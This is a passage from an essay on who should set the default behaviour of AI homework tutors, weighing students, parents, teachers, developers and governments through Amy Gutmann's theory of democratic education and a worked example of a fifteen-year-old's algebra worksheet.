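These preferences may not determine how the model responds to a student. It preferred the scenario in which the learner finds the pattern, but a general chatbot given only an equation usually solves it. Training on what users like may affect the model's behavior more than its opinions about teaching do, or those opinions may appear only when someone asks for them.

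Agreement with experts is an odd standard. None of Autenrieth's experts ranked achievement as the top priority for an AI, and 82% ranked it last of four. Many parents would rank it first, as would a student who needs a certain grade to get into a course, so a developer who copied the panel's ranking would be siding against them.

### Governments and the danger of one view

Any single company that held back answers would lose students to an easier tutor. A government could solve this problem by binding every company to the same rule. Voters can also remove a government, and parents who dislike a curriculum can campaign against it. Parents have no comparable way to influence how a chatbot behaves by default.

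Governments are slow, though. England's rules against giving full solutions by default came in January 2026, just over three years after ChatGPT. By then, pupils who had been in their first year of secondary school when ChatGPT came out were preparing for GCSEs. Voters also have little control over details like these, since no election will be decided by when a tutor should show a worked example.

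When a government acts, it tends to apply one theory to everyone. England's standards favour hints, while followers of John Sweller would start beginners with full solutions. If the standards are wrong, every school that follows them will make the same mistake, and researchers will have few other schools for comparison.

The risk is greater in subjects where people disagree about values. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on 70 political statements, once without standing instructions and once under each of 12 sets of instructions describing a political outlook. The instructions explained about 88% of the variation in the models' economic positions and 93% in their social positions, while the company that made the model explained less than 3%.

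The figures are partly a product of the design, since some of the instructions described extreme views. But the models could have departed from the instructions, and they rarely did. Whoever writes the instructions for a history tutor can therefore largely decide what it says about a strike or a war, and a ministry could do that for a whole country. The result also weakens the claim that developers have to make these choices themselves, because their models will follow choices made by others.

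### Sharing authority

The political theorist Amy Gutmann asked in *Democratic Education* (1987) who should have authority over how future citizens learn. Hauptli (2026), in *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education*, sets out the three answers she rejects:

- **The family state.** Experts who know what is good run education through the state, as Plato wanted. Gutmann objects that parents and citizens have a claim to share in shaping the next generation even when the experts are right.
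- **The state of families.** Parents have exclusive authority. But children then may never meet ways of life other than their own family's, or learn to respect people who live differently.
- **The state of individuals.** Education stays neutral so that children can choose freely, a view Gutmann finds in John Stuart Mill. She replies that children need some guidance before they can choose sensibly, and that people reasonably value other things besides freedom.

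A tutor that always did what the student asked would resemble Gutmann's state of individuals, and one that only parents could configure would resemble her state of families. Her objection to Plato also applies to researchers. If a trial proved that hints teach more than explanations, schools would have an excellent reason to use hints, but the trial wouldn't give the researchers the right to impose them.

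Gutmann (1993), in *Democracy & Democratic Education*, argues for balancing authority among parents, professionals and the public, with none holding all of it. She also rules out "self-appointed vanguards who shield themselves from public accountability". She was writing long before chatbots, but a company that sets a tutor's default aims for millions of children and answers to none of their schools fits that description fairly well.

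Two principles limit what any of these authorities may do. Nonrepression forbids them to use education to stop children from thinking rationally about different ways of life, and requires them to teach that kind of thinking. Nondiscrimination forbids them to deny any child an adequate education. Governments keep the final responsibility for both, even if private organisations run the schools, so a ministry that buys a tutoring AI can't hand that responsibility to the supplier.

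Critics think this gives the state too much authority. Public Discourse, an opinion site, places Gutmann among theorists who put the state ahead of parents in education. She rejects exclusive state authority, but the state usually has to decide when a parent has broken one of her principles.

The difficulty is different for tutors because most of the choices fall well inside her limits. A tutor might break one of those limits by refusing to discuss religion or by giving full explanations only to paying families, but not by choosing whether to show a fifteen-year-old all four lines of an equation.

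Gutmann is more useful on how to divide authority over teaching. Hauptli (2023), in *Supplement for Fourth Class*, quotes her view that a school board may set the curriculum but must not dictate how teachers teach it. She thinks students can't learn intellectual independence from teachers who have none, but warns that too much autonomy leads to "the insolence of office". She also thinks students should get more say as they mature. Her example is John Dewey's school in Chicago, where even the youngest pupils had real responsibilities but the school did not put the curriculum to a vote.

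### A worksheet at ten at night

Suppose it is ten at night, and a fifteen-year-old has ten equations like 4(2x − 1) = 28 due at nine the next morning. The student has tried three, got two wrong, and asks the tutor for full solutions to all ten.

| Who decides | What the tutor would do |
|---|---|
| Student, tonight | Give all ten solutions |
| Student, in September | Give hints, as agreed |
| Parent worried about marks | Give the solutions and explain them |
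| Parent worried about sleep | Stop, and write a note to the teacher |
| Teacher | Explain one of the wrong answers, then leave the rest to the student |
| Developer of a general chatbot | Give all ten solutions and offer to explain |
| England's education department | Ask for a first step, and record repeated requests for answers |

The student has a reasonable case. Adults took about 13 minutes to do three problems with Asher and colleagues' questioning tutor, and about seven minutes with explanations. At that pace, the seven remaining equations would take half an hour with questions or a quarter of an hour with explanations, and the student still has two wrong answers to correct. Copying would take five minutes. A tired student may not learn much in the extra time.

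But the student hasn't understood the bracket, and ten solutions won't show whether that has changed. The teacher will see a perfect worksheet and move on. The student largely can't see this problem, which is the best reason for somebody else to have a say in what the tutor aims at.

The teacher's version seems the best of these. The two wrong answers show that the student made a real attempt, so even a cautious tutor can explain one of those problems in full. The student can then try the other one alone. If the student gets it right, they have learned the method and can do as many of the rest as time allows. If not, the teacher needs to know.

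This works only if the teacher will accept an unfinished worksheet. A student who loses marks for handing in four honest answers has good reason to open another chatbot and hand in ten. The teacher sets the deadline and the marks, and in this case they matter more than the tutor's instructions. If the teacher accepts unfinished work, the parent's note is also unnecessary, because the tutor can tell the student to stop at half past ten and hand in what they have.

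### Who decides what, and at what age

The case involves several decisions, and different people are best placed to make them. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) proposes describing each decision separately. Each description covers who can start, veto or override an action, how the software presents the options, what counts as evidence, who answers for mistakes, and how long to wait before judging the result.

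Their example is a student who gets stuck. If a hint appears automatically after several mistakes, the system has largely decided that the student needs help, whereas a student who has to ask for the hint makes that decision. The screen also leaves out options such as taking a break or asking a teacher, so a student with many buttons to choose from can still lack the option that would help most.

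Borchers and colleagues don't say who should decide, but they favour "bounded agency", which means giving learners a few choices that matter and that they can understand, letting them reverse a choice where possible, and teaching them to choose better over time. More choice isn't enough by itself. In an experiment they cite, learners in a Python course who had more choice and better information were more motivated but didn't learn more, perhaps because choosing took effort.

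Combining this with Gutmann suggests a rough division:

| Decision | Under 13 | 13 to 17 | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the student should learn | Government and school | Government and school, with some choice of subjects | Student |
| How much help to give on assigned work | Teacher | Teacher, but the student can override it openly | Student, within the course's rules |
| How much help to give on the student's own questions | Parent | Student | Student |
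| Who sees the record | Teacher and parent | Teacher, with the student's knowledge | Student |
| When to stop for the night | Parent | Parent and student | Student |

The table omits developers because their main duties shouldn't vary with the user. A tutor should be accurate and should say when it is holding something back, no matter who set it up. Developers would still set the defaults for people who never change them, and governments could require those defaults to be public so that schools and parents could object.

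The fifteen-year-old's worksheet is assigned work, so the teacher's setting applies. The student can override it to get a full solution, and the teacher can see when they do. If students lose marks for overriding it, they will use another chatbot instead. The teacher should use the record only as a reason to go over brackets again, and even then some students won't want to leave a record. Letting students see everything the teacher sees would address part of the complaint about surveillance that Nagashima and colleagues heard.

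Age is a crude way to divide authority, since some thirteen-year-olds manage their work better than some adults. But age determines only who decides. How much help to give should depend on what the student knows, and age is a poor guide to that. A teacher could reasonably allow full worked examples to a seventeen-year-old who is new to algebra and only hints to a twelve-year-old who has done fifty equations.

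The question is harder when a parent disagrees with the teacher. A simple rule would let parents make the tutor stricter on assigned work but not more generous. This would stop a parent from loosening the settings for an easier evening when the child needs to practise algebra. But it would also stop the parent of a dyslexic child from adding help that the teacher had never set up. That parent needs to be able to appeal to the school, and appeals favour parents with the time and confidence to make them. A default that gives extra help after several failed attempts would protect more of these children than appeals would.

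Weak teachers cause a similar problem. The Turkish trial suggests that the students who most need a well-set tutor may have the teachers least likely to set it well. A school should therefore check how its teachers have set the tutor, as it would check their marking, and give them sensible default settings. If it left every setting to individual teachers, settings would vary between classrooms, and some teachers would not have chosen theirs deliberately.

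This division depends on the tutor being able to identify which questions are homework. A school's own software can do this because the teacher put the worksheet there. A general chatbot receives only an equation, and a student who wants the solution without a record can say the question is private. A photograph of ten numbered problems strongly suggests homework, but a parent checking a child's answers would send the same picture.

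On a teenager's account, the chatbot could ask whether the equation is for school and offer hints if it is. Many teenagers would say no, but the question would still help students like those who asked for a schools mode, and everyone else would only have to type one more word to get the answer.
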